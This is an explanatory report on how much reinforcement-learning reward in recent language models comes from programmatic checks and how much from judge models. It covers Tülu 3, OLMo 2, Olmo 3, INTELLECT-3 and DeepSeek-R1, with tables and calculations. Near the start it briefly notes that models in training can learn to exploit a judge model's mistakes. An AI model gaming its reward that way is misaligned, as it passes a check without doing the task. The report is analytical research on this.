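# How much of the reinforcement learning in published AI models is scored by checks and how much by models: what the 2024–2026 reports state in numbers

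## Types of reward and ways to count their shares

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models apply it late in training, once a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The score is the reward, and whatever produces it is the grader. Some graders are programs that compare a final number with an answer key or run code against tests. Others are neural networks that read the attempt and judge it. Many recent models learn from both, but their developers describe the proportions inconsistently. One report gives prompt counts, another gives training steps, and another gives only a list of subjects.

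The proportions matter because programs and judge models fail in different ways as graders. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that in mathematics, programs often reject correct answers, while models in training can learn to exploit a judge model's mistakes.

### How one training step works

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises the method as a cycle in which the model samples several answers to each of several questions, is adjusted towards the correct ones, and then repeats the process with the same questions.

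At each training step, the software draws a batch of tasks from a pool, and the model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each task. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A grader gives every rollout a reward, and the software then updates the model's parameters to make higher-scoring rollouts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run with a 32-billion-parameter model in which each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in total. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

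A common update rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others on the same task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, write the comparison as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts on the task, std is the standard deviation of their rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage A_i determines whether training makes rollout i more or less likely, and how strongly. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task gives the model no signal in that step.

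The formula treats a reward of 1 the same whether it comes from a unit test or a judge model, so a developer can mix both kinds of task in one batch. The number of rollouts each kind of grader scores is therefore a reasonable first measure of its share of the training.

### Graders in order of their dependence on a model

**Answer match and test execution** score responses without a model. Lambert's example for mathematics is the sum of the primes below 20. A short search pattern extracts the final answer, and a program compares it with 77 and gives a reward of 1 if they match. For code, the example is a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The grader runs it on inputs with known outputs, such as 55 for the tenth number. Usually all tests must pass, though some developers give partial credit. This type of grader can also check the results of a model's actions. One NVIDIA environment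 gives the model 27 tools and five databases and checks by rule whether it completed an office task. All of these are verifiable rewards, and training on them is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that dates from the 2024 Tülu 3 recipe.

**A reference-based judge** is a model that decides whether an answer agrees with a known correct one. It helps where the same answer can be written in many ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference answer is −4ni and the response is −4in. The two are equal, but a rule-based checker built on a standard algebra library rejected the response because the order of the symbols and the typesetting of i differed. The judge receives the problem, the reference and the response, and labels the answers equivalent or not equivalent. In 168 cases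 where OpenAI's o3 model, as judge, disagreed with the rule-based checker, human annotators sided with o3 94.05% of the time. The judge has little latitude because it is given the correct answer. Some versions allow a little more, such as a sample grader in OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a feature that the company is phasing out, which awards 0.5 to an answer that is only somewhat similar to the reference.

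**A rubric judge** scores an attempt against a written list of criteria. In one environment in NVIDIA's *Browse Environments*, a catalogue of more than 100 sets of tasks with their graders, a model marks olympiad proofs from 0 to 7. In medicine, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give one point for advising the user to call an ambulance and another for asking how long the pain has lasted. Gupta and Joshi treat badly chosen criteria as a source of error separate from the judge's own mistakes, which a more accurate judge does not remove.

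**A preference reward model** learns from pairs of answers, ranked by people or another model, to predict which answer the rankers would prefer. It needs no reference answer or written criteria. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes a three-stage procedure in which developers fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations, train the reward model on human preferences, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where the score has to reflect clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. Most preference reward models output only a number, but a generative reward model (GenRM) writes out its reasoning first. NVIDIA's catalogue includes a GenRM that compares answers in pairs.

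**A hybrid reward** combines a programmatic check with a model's score on the same attempt, so its dependence on the model varies with the design. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader that runs tests on a program and then uses a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety. If the final reward is the sum of the two scores, the judge affects every rollout. Other designs are cascades, such as TinyV in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which runs a small verifier model only on answers that the rule-based check has rejected. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines a rule-based verdict with a reward model's continuous score, after a plain weighted combination of the two had performed poorly.

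These designs have to be counted differently. If a weighted sum includes a model's score, the whole domain counts as model-judged. In a cascade, a model judges only the attempts that the program rejects, so the model-judged share could be anywhere from none of the domain to all of it unless the report gives a rejection rate. Some combined graders use no model at all. OpenAI's example averages an approximate text match on a person's name with an exact match on the e-mail address.

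### Why a domain name does not fix the grader

Developers mostly describe their RL data by domain, such as mathematics, code, science or chat. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, object that the learning signal depends on what a grader can check, and they sort data by type of verification instead. It is still common to assume that each domain has its own grader, and *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) includes this assumption in its definition of multi-domain RL. The assumption holds when a developer has set up a separate grader for each domain, but readers can't tell whether this is the case from a table that only labels the data "science".

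The same science question can be scored by a check or by a model, depending on the form of the answer. SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions, offers ten options for a problem about the representations of a finite group. The model picks one, and a string match determines the reward. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from questions of this kind, so that the model had to write out a mathematical expression, and used a model to judge whether it was equivalent to the reference answer. This also made the task harder. On the affected questions, o3's score fell from 69.10% to 62.90%, and that of the open-weight Qwen3-235B fell from 69.33% to 55.58%.

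In NVIDIA's catalogue, scoring methods vary within a single heading. Of the 16 environments under "Math & Science", five are scored by a program alone, six by a model alone and five by both (calculated from the entries). Among database tasks, two environments run the model's query and compare the results with the correct ones, while a third uses a judge model to decide whether the query is equivalent to the correct one. Scoring also varies for instruction following, where a program can test whether a reply has valid JSON syntax, but NVIDIA's environment for IFBench, a set of 57 instruction types, uses a model. "Chat" can likewise include both a request for exactly three bullet points, which can be checked by counting, and a request for a kinder tone, which requires judgment.

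Labels for the grader can also be misleading. The catalogue classes one translation environment as "execution", although the program it executes is a neural network that estimates translation quality. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes all 92,000 examples of its GURU dataset as verifiable, but a verifier model with 1.5 billion parameters scores the 3,600 science examples by comparing each response with a reference answer. About 4% of the dataset is therefore model-judged (calculated), if a model-judged reward is defined as one that depends on a neural network's output.

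### Five possible denominators

Developers count RL data in distinct prompts, tasks drawn per batch, training steps, tokens or grading cost. The share judged by models can differ greatly depending on the unit, even within one run.

Counts of *distinct prompts* are the easiest to find, because tables of datasets list them. The prompt share is the number of prompts that a given type of grader scores, divided by all prompts. It doesn't account for repeated use of the same prompts. Li and colleagues express total training data as unique data multiplied by a reuse rate, and that rate can differ between domains. The set of prompts that a developer describes may also differ from the set used. For one set of experiments, Cheng and colleagues took 3,000 examples from each of GURU's six domains, which raised the model-judged science portion from about 4% to about 17% of prompts (calculated).

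Counting *tasks drawn per batch* comes closer to measuring what the model is trained on. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) reports both prompt counts and batch weights for a 15-billion-parameter model trained at ServiceNow. All five graders are programs, so the model-judged share is zero by either measure, but the prompt counts and batch weights clearly differ.

| Domain | Prompts, approx. | Share of prompts (calculated) | Target share of rollouts (printed) |
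|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 129,000 | 48.9% | 40% |
| Code | 24,000 | 9.1% | 25% |
| Instruction following | 95,000 | 36.0% | 10% |
| Logic puzzles | 12,000 | 4.5% | 15% |
| Function calling | 4,000 | 1.5% | 10% |

By the checkpoint that the team selected, after 683,000 rollouts, each function-calling prompt had received roughly 17 rollouts on average and each instruction-following prompt fewer than one (calculated). Function calling's share of the prompts therefore understates its share of the rollouts more than sixfold, while instruction following's share of the prompts overstates its share of the rollouts. If a judge had scored either task, counting prompts would have misstated how much of the training it scored.

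A domain's actual share of training may differ from its published batch weight. Short or easy tasks finish sooner, and in the first logged window of the ServiceNow run, function calling supplied 20.5% of completed rollouts against a target of 10%, while logic supplied 5.7% against 15%. The team's software corrects for this by drawing more often from domains that are below target, and by the selected checkpoint the average deviation was 0.027 percentage points. That correction applies to completed rollouts, but many developers afterwards discard tasks on which all rollouts earned the same reward, which removes more from some domains than from others. This filter may well favour judged tasks, since a judge with a fine-grained scale will seldom give a whole group of rollouts identical scores.

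A domain's weight doesn't always affect how often the domain is drawn. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), a study of data mixtures in general, compares four ways to use the weight. Two use it to choose data, either by fixing the composition of every batch or by setting the probability that a whole batch comes from one domain. The other two draw all domains equally often and multiply the loss (the quantity that training minimises) by the weight. A reported "20%" is therefore a batch share only if the developer used it to choose tasks.

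A task type's share of each batch can affect learning separately from its share of the pool. In *FEAST*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on three puzzle games, with 32 tasks per update and eight rollouts per task. One schedule treated the games equally, and other, sparse schedules gave a chosen game the smallest quota. The team compared results after the chosen game had supplied 256 tasks, which took 24 updates under the equal schedule and 104 under the sparse one. A count of that game's prompts would therefore be the same for both schedules, but on the same tasks in the same order, the sparse schedule trailed by 18.36 percentage points in Mastermind, 9.77 in Sokoban and 1.95 in Countdown.

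*Training steps* are a useful unit when a developer trains in stages, each with its own grader. They cannot separate judged tasks from checked ones when every batch contains both. Steps also vary in size, from 256 rollouts per update in the puzzle experiment to 512 in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run. DeepSeek also sampled 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, so each round of sampling led to 16 updates. A "step" in another developer's table could mean either the round or the update.

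Counting by *tokens* gives more weight to long rollouts. After RL training, the ServiceNow model averaged 11,300 tokens per answer on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 1,900 on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject knowledge test. If judged tasks have shorter answers than other tasks, their share of tokens is smaller than their share of the batch.

Counting by *grading computation* usually shifts the shares the other way, toward models, because a judge runs a neural network on each rollout it scores, while an answer match takes almost no computation. Among the systems that Gupta and Joshi survey, TinyV's selective use of a small verifier added 6% to the time per step, and another combination of rules and a model added 25.7% to training time. A developer's published figure for grading computation therefore gives some evidence of how much it uses judges, but converting that figure into a share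 of tasks requires knowing how much computation a single judgment takes.

### The batch-share formula

When a developer publishes batch weights and the graders inside each domain, the model-judged batch share follows from a weighted sum:

s_j = Σ_d w_d · j_d

The sum runs over the domains d. The weight w_d is the fraction of drawn tasks that come from domain d, and the weights add up to 1. The term j_d is the fraction of that domain's tasks that a model scores, so it is 0 if a program scores them all and 1 if a model does. Calculating j_d from the dataset gives the right value only if the software draws tasks uniformly within the domain, as ServiceNow's does.

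A hypothetical mix of 10,000 prompts shows how much the result can differ from the prompt share. Half of its science questions are multiple choice, and a reference-based judge scores the other half.

| Domain | Prompts | Fraction a model scores (j_d) | Model-judged prompts | Batch weight (w_d) | w_d · j_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Code | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
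| Science | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chat | 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Models judge 10% of the prompts in the mix but 40% of the tasks in each batch, because the run reuses chat prompts more often than mathematics prompts. Each batch of 100 tasks includes 30 chat tasks, so the run goes through all 500 chat prompts in about 17 steps, while the mathematics prompts last for 200 steps. By step 200, each chat prompt has come up 12 times on average and each mathematics prompt once.

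Other units give different shares for the same run. If mathematics and code rollouts average 10,000 tokens, science rollouts 5,000 and chat rollouts 1,000, the model-judged share of tokens is about 13%. If one judgment costs 20 times as much as one programmatic check, judges account for about 93% of the grading cost. Counting steps doesn't separate the two types of reward, because all 200 steps contain judged tasks.

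From here on, this report quotes shares as developers printed them and labels any share worked out from published counts "calculated". If a developer gives prompt counts without batch weights, only a prompt share can be calculated. If a developer's report leaves the type of grader unclear, the calculation gives a range from the lowest possible share to the highest. For example, if the developer of the invented mix had written only that science rewards come "from rules or a judge", j_d for science could be anything from 0 to 1, and the model-judged batch share would be 30–50% (calculated).

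## The fully open releases Tülu 3, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and INTELLECT-3

Most developers of open-weight models release the trained parameters but not the training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, and the company Prime Intellect also release their RL tasks and the code that scores them. In Ai2's models, the share of RL prompts that a model judges rose from zero in 2024 to between 20% and 29% in 2025 (calculated). The share is harder to determine for Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3, because a program and a judge model divide the scoring in its two largest environments.

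### Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term RLVR. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to imitate good answers, preference tuning taught them to favour the better of two answers, and RL came last. Other researchers had already rewarded models for mathematics answers that passed a check. *Tülu 3* made this a regular stage in training a general-purpose assistant and extended it to instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them.

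| Source of RL prompts | Prompts | Share (calculated) | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K training set (grade-school mathematics) | 7,473 | 25.0% | Exact match with the extracted answer |
| MATH training set (competition mathematics) | 7,500 | 25.0% | Exact match with the extracted answer |
| Checkable instructions | 14,973 | 50.0% | A function for each type of constraint |
| Total | 29,946 | 100% | |

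To make the checkable instructions, the team took requests from an older dataset and added constraints from IFEval, a benchmark whose 25 constraint types include word limits. A correct attempt earns a reward of 10 and a wrong one earns 0. An attempt that hits the length limit before finishing gets a penalty of 10. Programs do all of this scoring, so the model-judged share of the RL stage is 0% by any unit of measurement.

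In this stage, a preference reward model supplied the starting weights for the value model but did not grade answers. The value model is a second network that the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses to predict how much reward an unfinished attempt will earn. Starting from the reward model's weights worked better than starting from those of the preference-tuned model. The team also tried adding the reward model's score to the programmatic reward on GSM8K. They left it out because the programmatic reward alone did better on GSM8K and the added score made the average across benchmarks noisier.

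### The preference-tuning stage before RL

A model's judgment had far more influence on the stage before RL, direct preference optimization (DPO). For each prompt, Lambert and colleagues collected answers from four models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the answer with the highest mean rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower means. DPO then raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without training a separate reward model.

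The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 preference pairs and the 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302. GPT-4o's ratings determined the preferred answer in all of them except 19,890 pairs in the smaller model's mix. For each of those, GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to relax one constraint, and the answer to the rewritten prompt served as the rejected answer because it broke the original constraint.

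Counting preference tuning as well raises the model-judged share from 0% to 83.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 91.8% for the 70-billion-parameter one (calculated). The stages are better kept separate because DPO isn't RL: the model learns from a fixed set of pairs and makes no attempts of its own during training. But Ai2 chose DPO partly because it needed less compute. The team also ran PPO against a reward model trained on preference data, and the average scores were close to those from DPO. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. Had Ai2 used PPO instead, much the same preferences would have determined the RL rewards, and most of Tülu 3's RL prompts would have been model-judged.

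The combined share also depends heavily on the unit counted, because training uses each preference pair once and each RL prompt many times. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the share can be calculated in three ways from the published settings.

| Unit | Preference tuning | RL | Model-judged share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs or prompts | 334,302 | 29,946 | 91.8% |
| Answers used in training | 668,604 | up to 400,000 | at least 62.6% |
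| GPU-hours of training | 1,216 | up to 2,880 | at least 29.7% |

The RL figures are upper limits because Ai2 released a checkpoint from before the end of the run. The GPU-hours leave out writing and rating the answers in the pairs. Counting these steps would raise the model-judged share further.

Benchmark scores suggest that the preference stage shaped the final model more than RL did. The preference stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 60.6 to 64.7, and RL added 0.4 points. The larger model's average rose from 72.6 to 76.2 in the preference stage and did not change after RL. RL mostly helped on benchmarks that had a matching check in training. In the smaller model, it raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6, MATH from 42.0 to 43.7 and IFEval from 81.1 to 82.4.

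Both stages include instructions with constraints that a program can check, but they use different graders. The preference data include 65,530 such prompts, and GPT-4o's ratings decided which answer was better. In one experiment, the team ran the checking programs on the preferred answers in another set of more than 66,000 pairs, and about 26,000 passed. In roughly three out of five cases (calculated), GPT-4o had therefore given its top rating to an answer that broke a constraint, although all four candidates may have failed in some of these cases. Keeping only the pairs that passed raised the IFEval score by one point but slightly lowered the overall average, so the final mix uses the unfiltered ratings.

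### OLMo 2

For OLMo 2, Ai2 applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect whether a model was trained on a given text, lists the GSM8K training set, the MATH training set and prompts from Tülu 3 as OLMo 2's RL data. Programs can score all three, so the model-judged share of RL prompts is again 0%. Ai2 also kept the preference stage, in which a model rates the answers.

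The data changes that *OLMo-Detect* describes concern supervised fine-tuning. For the versions with 1 and 32 billion parameters, Ai2 removed prompts that mention a date cutoff, because they had led the model to invent one. It also kept synthetic mathematics problems only if five sampled solutions produced a majority answer. The RL algorithm also changed from PPO to GRPO in Ai2's public scripts, which an outside team used to re-run OLMo 2's post-training for *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). GRPO needs no value model, so this change also removes the reward model's remaining role in the RL stage.

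### Olmo 3

Judge models entered Ai2's RL stage with Olmo 3. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, added code and general chat to the domains, and a program can't score most chat. The family comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and its Instruct models answer directly. The report lists prompts by dataset, and adding up the rows gives these totals:

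| Domain | Think prompts | Share | Instruct prompts | Share | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 28.8% | 64,000 | 37.2% | Program compares the answer with a reference |
| Instruction following | 30,186 | 28.8% | 38,000 | 22.1% | Functions check every constraint |
| Code | 23,110 | 22.0% | 20,000 | 11.6% | Test cases |
| General chat | 21,387 | 20.4% | 49,950 | 29.0% | Judge model |
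| Total | 104,869 | 100% | 171,950 | 100% | |

Models therefore score the responses to 20.4% of prompts for Think and 29.0% for Instruct (calculated). Mathematics and instruction-following rewards are either 0 or 1. For code, the team tried both an all-or-nothing reward and the percentage of tests passed.

The judge is Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. It scores each chat response between 0 and 1, based on the prompt, the response and, for some prompts, a reference answer. Its instructions are to score the quality of the response, so even with a reference answer it has more latitude than a judge that only decides whether two formulas are equal.

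Three sources each supply 7,129 of the Think model's chat prompts. The first, WildChat, is a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The second, Multi-Subject RLVR, consists of college-level exam questions with answers by domain experts, so a third of the prompts labeled general chat in the table are closer to a knowledge test. The last source is Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. GPT-4.1 rewrote this data for clarity and extracted reference answers from it.

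Ettinger and colleagues don't say which prompt sources go to which version of the judge. The exam questions and the Tülu 3 prompts have reference answers, but the description of WildChat mentions none. If the judge uses a reference for the first two sources and not for WildChat, it has one for most of the prompts it scores in both Think and Instruct. It would score 13.6% of all Think prompts with a reference and 6.8% without one. For Instruct, the figures are 18.1% and 10.9% (calculated).

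Models also helped build some of the programmatic checks. For two of the four code datasets in the Think mix, the team had models rewrite the problems and write solutions and test cases. It kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and discarded the tests the solution failed. These two datasets supply 12,070 of the 23,110 Think code prompts, or 52% (calculated). All 20,000 Instruct code prompts come from one of them. During training a program alone sets the reward, so the prompts count as verifiable, but an error in a model-written test can reward a wrong answer.

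The report gives no batch proportions beyond saying that the final run mixed the domains "roughly equally", with slightly more weight on mathematics and instruction following. Chat makes up 20.4% of the Think prompts and would make up 25% of the tasks drawn if the split were exactly equal, so chat's share of each Think batch probably lies between those figures. The training software could raise this share because it replaces any task on which all attempts earn the same reward, which probably happens less often in chat than in domains with a pass-or-fail check.

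There is no published figure for the compute used in grading either, but the settings cap the judge's output at 2,048 tokens per verdict. The model in training averaged 14,628 tokens per attempt, so if the judge scored a quarter of the attempts, it wrote at most about 3.5% as many tokens as that model (calculated). This percentage excludes the answers the judge had to read.

Ai2 justifies including chat with an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Think model. Training it on instruction following alone raised its IFEval scores but lowered its scores on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with a model as judge. Training on the full mix kept both high, which Ettinger and colleagues attribute to the judge's reward during training. But the mix also added mathematics and code, so the experiment doesn't isolate the judge's effect. The Instruct results are also evidence against the simple claim that more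 judged prompts keep chat scores high. The Instruct models had a larger share of judged prompts than the Think models, yet during RL the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 69.7 to 59.8 on AlpacaEval and the 7-billion-parameter version from 43.3 to 40.9.

Preference tuning affects Olmo 3's model-judged share differently from Tülu 3's. The Think model trained on 200,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. No model compared the two answers, because the team assumed the larger model's answer was better. Counting these pairs along with the RL prompts lowers the model-judged share from 20.4% to 7.0% (calculated). The Instruct model's 259,922 pairs include some made this way and some judged by GPT-4.1, but the report doesn't give the number of each. The model-judged share of Instruct's pairs and RL prompts together could therefore be anywhere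 from about 12% to 69% (calculated).

Ai2 soon extended the RL run of its largest Think model by 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, according to an Ai2 blog post quoted in VentureBeat's *Ai2's new Olmo 3.1 extends reinforcement learning training*. The extension made further passes over the same dataset, so the prompt share is unchanged. It used about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 39 times as many as the full RL run of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 (calculated). There are no new RL figures for Ai2's next language model, Olmo Hybrid. In its March newsletter, Ai2 (2026) lists the released stages as the base model, supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

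### INTELLECT-3

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Prime Intellect built it on a base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The RL tasks come from six types of environment, and the report gives sizes for five.

| Environment | Tasks | Share of counted tasks (calculated) | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
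| Science | 29,300 | 40.2% | Program and judge model |
| Mathematics | 21,200 | 29.1% | Program, with a judge model re-checking rejected answers |
| Logic | 11,600 | 15.9% | Programs for 29 kinds of puzzle and game |
| Code | 8,600 | 11.8% | Up to 15 test cases per problem |
| Deep research (web search) | 2,200 | 3.0% | Correct or incorrect; grader not specified |
| Software engineering | not given | not known | The test suite of the code repository |
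| Total counted | 72,900 | 100% | |

In mathematics, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. Senghaas and colleagues found that this wrongly rejected a "non-negligible fraction" of correct answers, so for INTELLECT-3 they used CompassVerifier-7B, a small model trained to compare answers, to recheck every answer the program had marked wrong. Olmo 3 uses only a program for its mathematics prompts, although the two models' training mixes draw on some of the same problem collections.

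The report doesn't give the share of answers that the program rejected, but other details of the training limit what it could be. Each step used 256 prompts with 16 attempts at each, and the software discarded prompts on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, so every remaining mathematics prompt had at least one failed attempt. An answer fails only if the program rejects it and the judge model does too. The judge must therefore have scored at least one attempt on practically every mathematics prompt that the model learned from, except those where the failed attempts never reached an answer. It may have scored as few as one attempt in 16, or about 6% (calculated).

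The science environment uses the same two graders, but the report doesn't give their order. If a prompt counts as model-judged whenever a judge can affect its reward, the model-judged share is 69% of the counted tasks, made up of mathematics and science, or 72% if a model also grades deep research (calculated). If a prompt counts only when a judge alone decides the reward, the share is between 0% and 3%, assuming science uses the same order as mathematics. Including the software-engineering tasks would lower the larger figures. Prime Intellect hosts more than 20,000 software images for these tasks, and if each image corresponded to one task, the 72% would fall to about 57% (calculated).

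These percentages are higher than Olmo 3's, but they cover a narrower kind of judgment. INTELLECT-3's RL stage has no chat environment, and its mathematics judge compares answers with a reference.

Each domain's share of a training batch can't be calculated from the report. The team "carefully tuned" the data mix during training to balance performance across domains, but the report doesn't give the mixing weights. The software also sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools by how often the model solved them, and stopped drawing problems the model always solved. The mix of domains could therefore have changed over the run even with fixed weights.

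Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* continues INTELLECT-3's training with more RL on mathematics, coding, software engineering and agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools. The introduction to its model card lists these domains without task counts, so it can't be used to update the shares of RL scored by checks and by models.

### Recounting the data

Because Ai2 publishes its datasets, other researchers can check its printed numbers. The OLMo 2 paper gives 939,104 prompts for one fine-tuning mix, while *OLMo-Detect* reports 939,344 in the released file, a difference of 240. Tülu 3's table for the same stage also totals 939,344, and includes 24 hand-written prompts that Ai2 repeated ten times each. The OLMo 2 figure may leave out those 240 entries.

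A recount could settle larger uncertainties in the RL figures. From Olmo 3's released records, a reader could check which chat prompts have a reference answer and how many of the Instruct model's preference pairs GPT-4.1 judged. Ai2 lists a separate RL dataset for each of the two sizes of Think model but prints only one column of counts, so a reader could also check whether both sizes used the same prompts. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect hosts the training environments on its public Environments Hub, and a reader could check the scoring code there to see what grades the deep-research answers and in which order the science graders run.

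Researchers also need the training code and logs, which Ai2 publishes, to find out how often training used each prompt. For example, the version of Ai2's code that an outside team used to re-run OLMo 2 averages the fine-tuning loss by default, but *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* found that Ai2's own logged run had summed it. With a log of the source of every task drawn, researchers could replace Olmo 3's "roughly equally" with an exact batch share.

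## DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2

The Chinese company DeepSeek keeps most of its training data private, so outsiders can't recount its prompts as they can Ai2's. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, models judged about 45% of the RL prompts (calculated from a published table). Those prompts were added only near the end, so models judged a much smaller part of the training itself. For DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, the company published exact task counts for agent training but none for reasoning or general tasks.

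### The RL prompts of DeepSeek-R1

The counts are in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025.

| Domain | Prompts | Share (calculated) | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | 17.8% | Program compares the final answer with a reference |
| Code | 17,000 | 11.6% | Hidden test cases or unit tests |
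| STEM | 22,000 | 15.1% | Program checks the chosen option |
| Logic | 15,000 | 10.3% | Program checks the chosen option or number |
| General | 66,000 | 45.2% | Two reward models |
| Total | 146,000 | 100% | |

For the first four domains, DeepSeek picked tasks that a program can score. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The STEM questions are all multiple choice, with four to eight options, and almost half are about chemistry. The logic problems from the web are also multiple choice, while the synthetic ones include ciphers, arithmetic puzzles and problems derived from the inputs and outputs of competition programs.

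The second programmatic reward for reasoning tasks is the proportion of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek added it because the model tended to mix languages. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance.

The general prompts ask for creative writing, editing, factual answers and role-play, and some test whether the model avoids harmful replies. For these prompts, DeepSeek used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, each trained on ranked responses. The supplement includes a ranking prompt that instructs a model to write its own answer first, compare two candidate answers with it, and choose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". During RL, the helpfulness model scores only the final summary shown to the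 user, which limits its influence on the reasoning. The harmlessness model scores both the summary and the reasoning.

### Why the prompt share is a range

The text beside the table describes 17,000 algorithm problems "along with 8k bug fixing problems", and says that the general data "additionally" includes 12,000 harmlessness questions. The table doesn't list the 8,000 problems or the 12,000 questions separately, and they could be subsets of its rows or additions to them.

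| Reading | Model-judged prompts | All prompts | Model-judged share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table includes both groups | 66,000 | 146,000 | 45.2% |
| Only the bug-fixing problems are extra | 66,000 | 154,000 | 42.9% |
| Only the harmlessness questions are extra | 78,000 | 158,000 | 49.4% |
| Both groups are extra | 78,000 | 166,000 | 47.0% |

The row labels favour the first reading, since the code row covers "Algorithm and Bug Fixing" and the general row covers "Helpfulness/Harmlessness". But the wording of the text favours the last. The share is between 43% and 49% under every reading, so the ambiguity matters little for a comparison with figures such as Olmo 3's 20% to 29%.

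The general row's output type, "Ranked Responses", is a harder problem to resolve. Reward models learn from ranked responses, whereas R1 writes a single answer to each prompt at a time. The row may therefore describe the data for training the reward models, with the same prompts reused in RL. If RL used different prompts, the number of judged prompts in RL could fall outside the range.

### The second RL stage

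DeepSeek trained R1 in alternating stages of supervised fine-tuning and RL.

| Stage | Tasks | Source of the reward, or filter for the examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | Thousands of worked reasoning examples | Correct final answer and readable format |
| First RL stage | Reasoning | Programs |
| Second fine-tuning | About 805,000 examples, 22% of them general (calculated) | For reasoning, programs, with a judge model for some answers |
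| Second RL stage, steps 1–1,300 | Reasoning | Programs |
| Second RL stage, steps 1,301–1,700 | Reasoning and general | Programs for reasoning, two reward models for general tasks |

Preference rewards were present in 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, or 23.5% (calculated). The share of tasks that a reward model scored was lower, because the same steps also contained reasoning tasks with programmatic rewards. If DeepSeek drew tasks in proportion to their numbers in the table or in one of the alternative readings, reward models scored 10% to 12% of the tasks drawn in the second stage (calculated). The prompt share is at least twice the batch share unless the final batches were almost entirely general tasks.

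Counting the first RL stage lowers the figure again. A rough estimate can be made from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek trained by RL on programmatic rewards without any prior fine-tuning. Its run passed step 8,000 and took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, which is at least 40 steps an hour. R1's training took about 80 hours on the same number of GPUs. At R1-Zero's pace, that would be at least about 3,200 steps, and the last 400 steps would be at most an eighth of the total (calculated). R1 probably trained more slowly because it already wrote long answers at the start, so it would have taken fewer steps in total and the fraction would be higher.

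The batch size is another reason to distrust the prompt count. If the full-size model used 32 different questions per step, as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run did, the last 400 steps could have used at most 12,800 questions (calculated). Even if those batches contained no reasoning tasks, more than four-fifths of the 66,000 general prompts would never have been used in R1's RL. The whole second stage could have used at most 54,400 questions, but the table lists at least 146,000.

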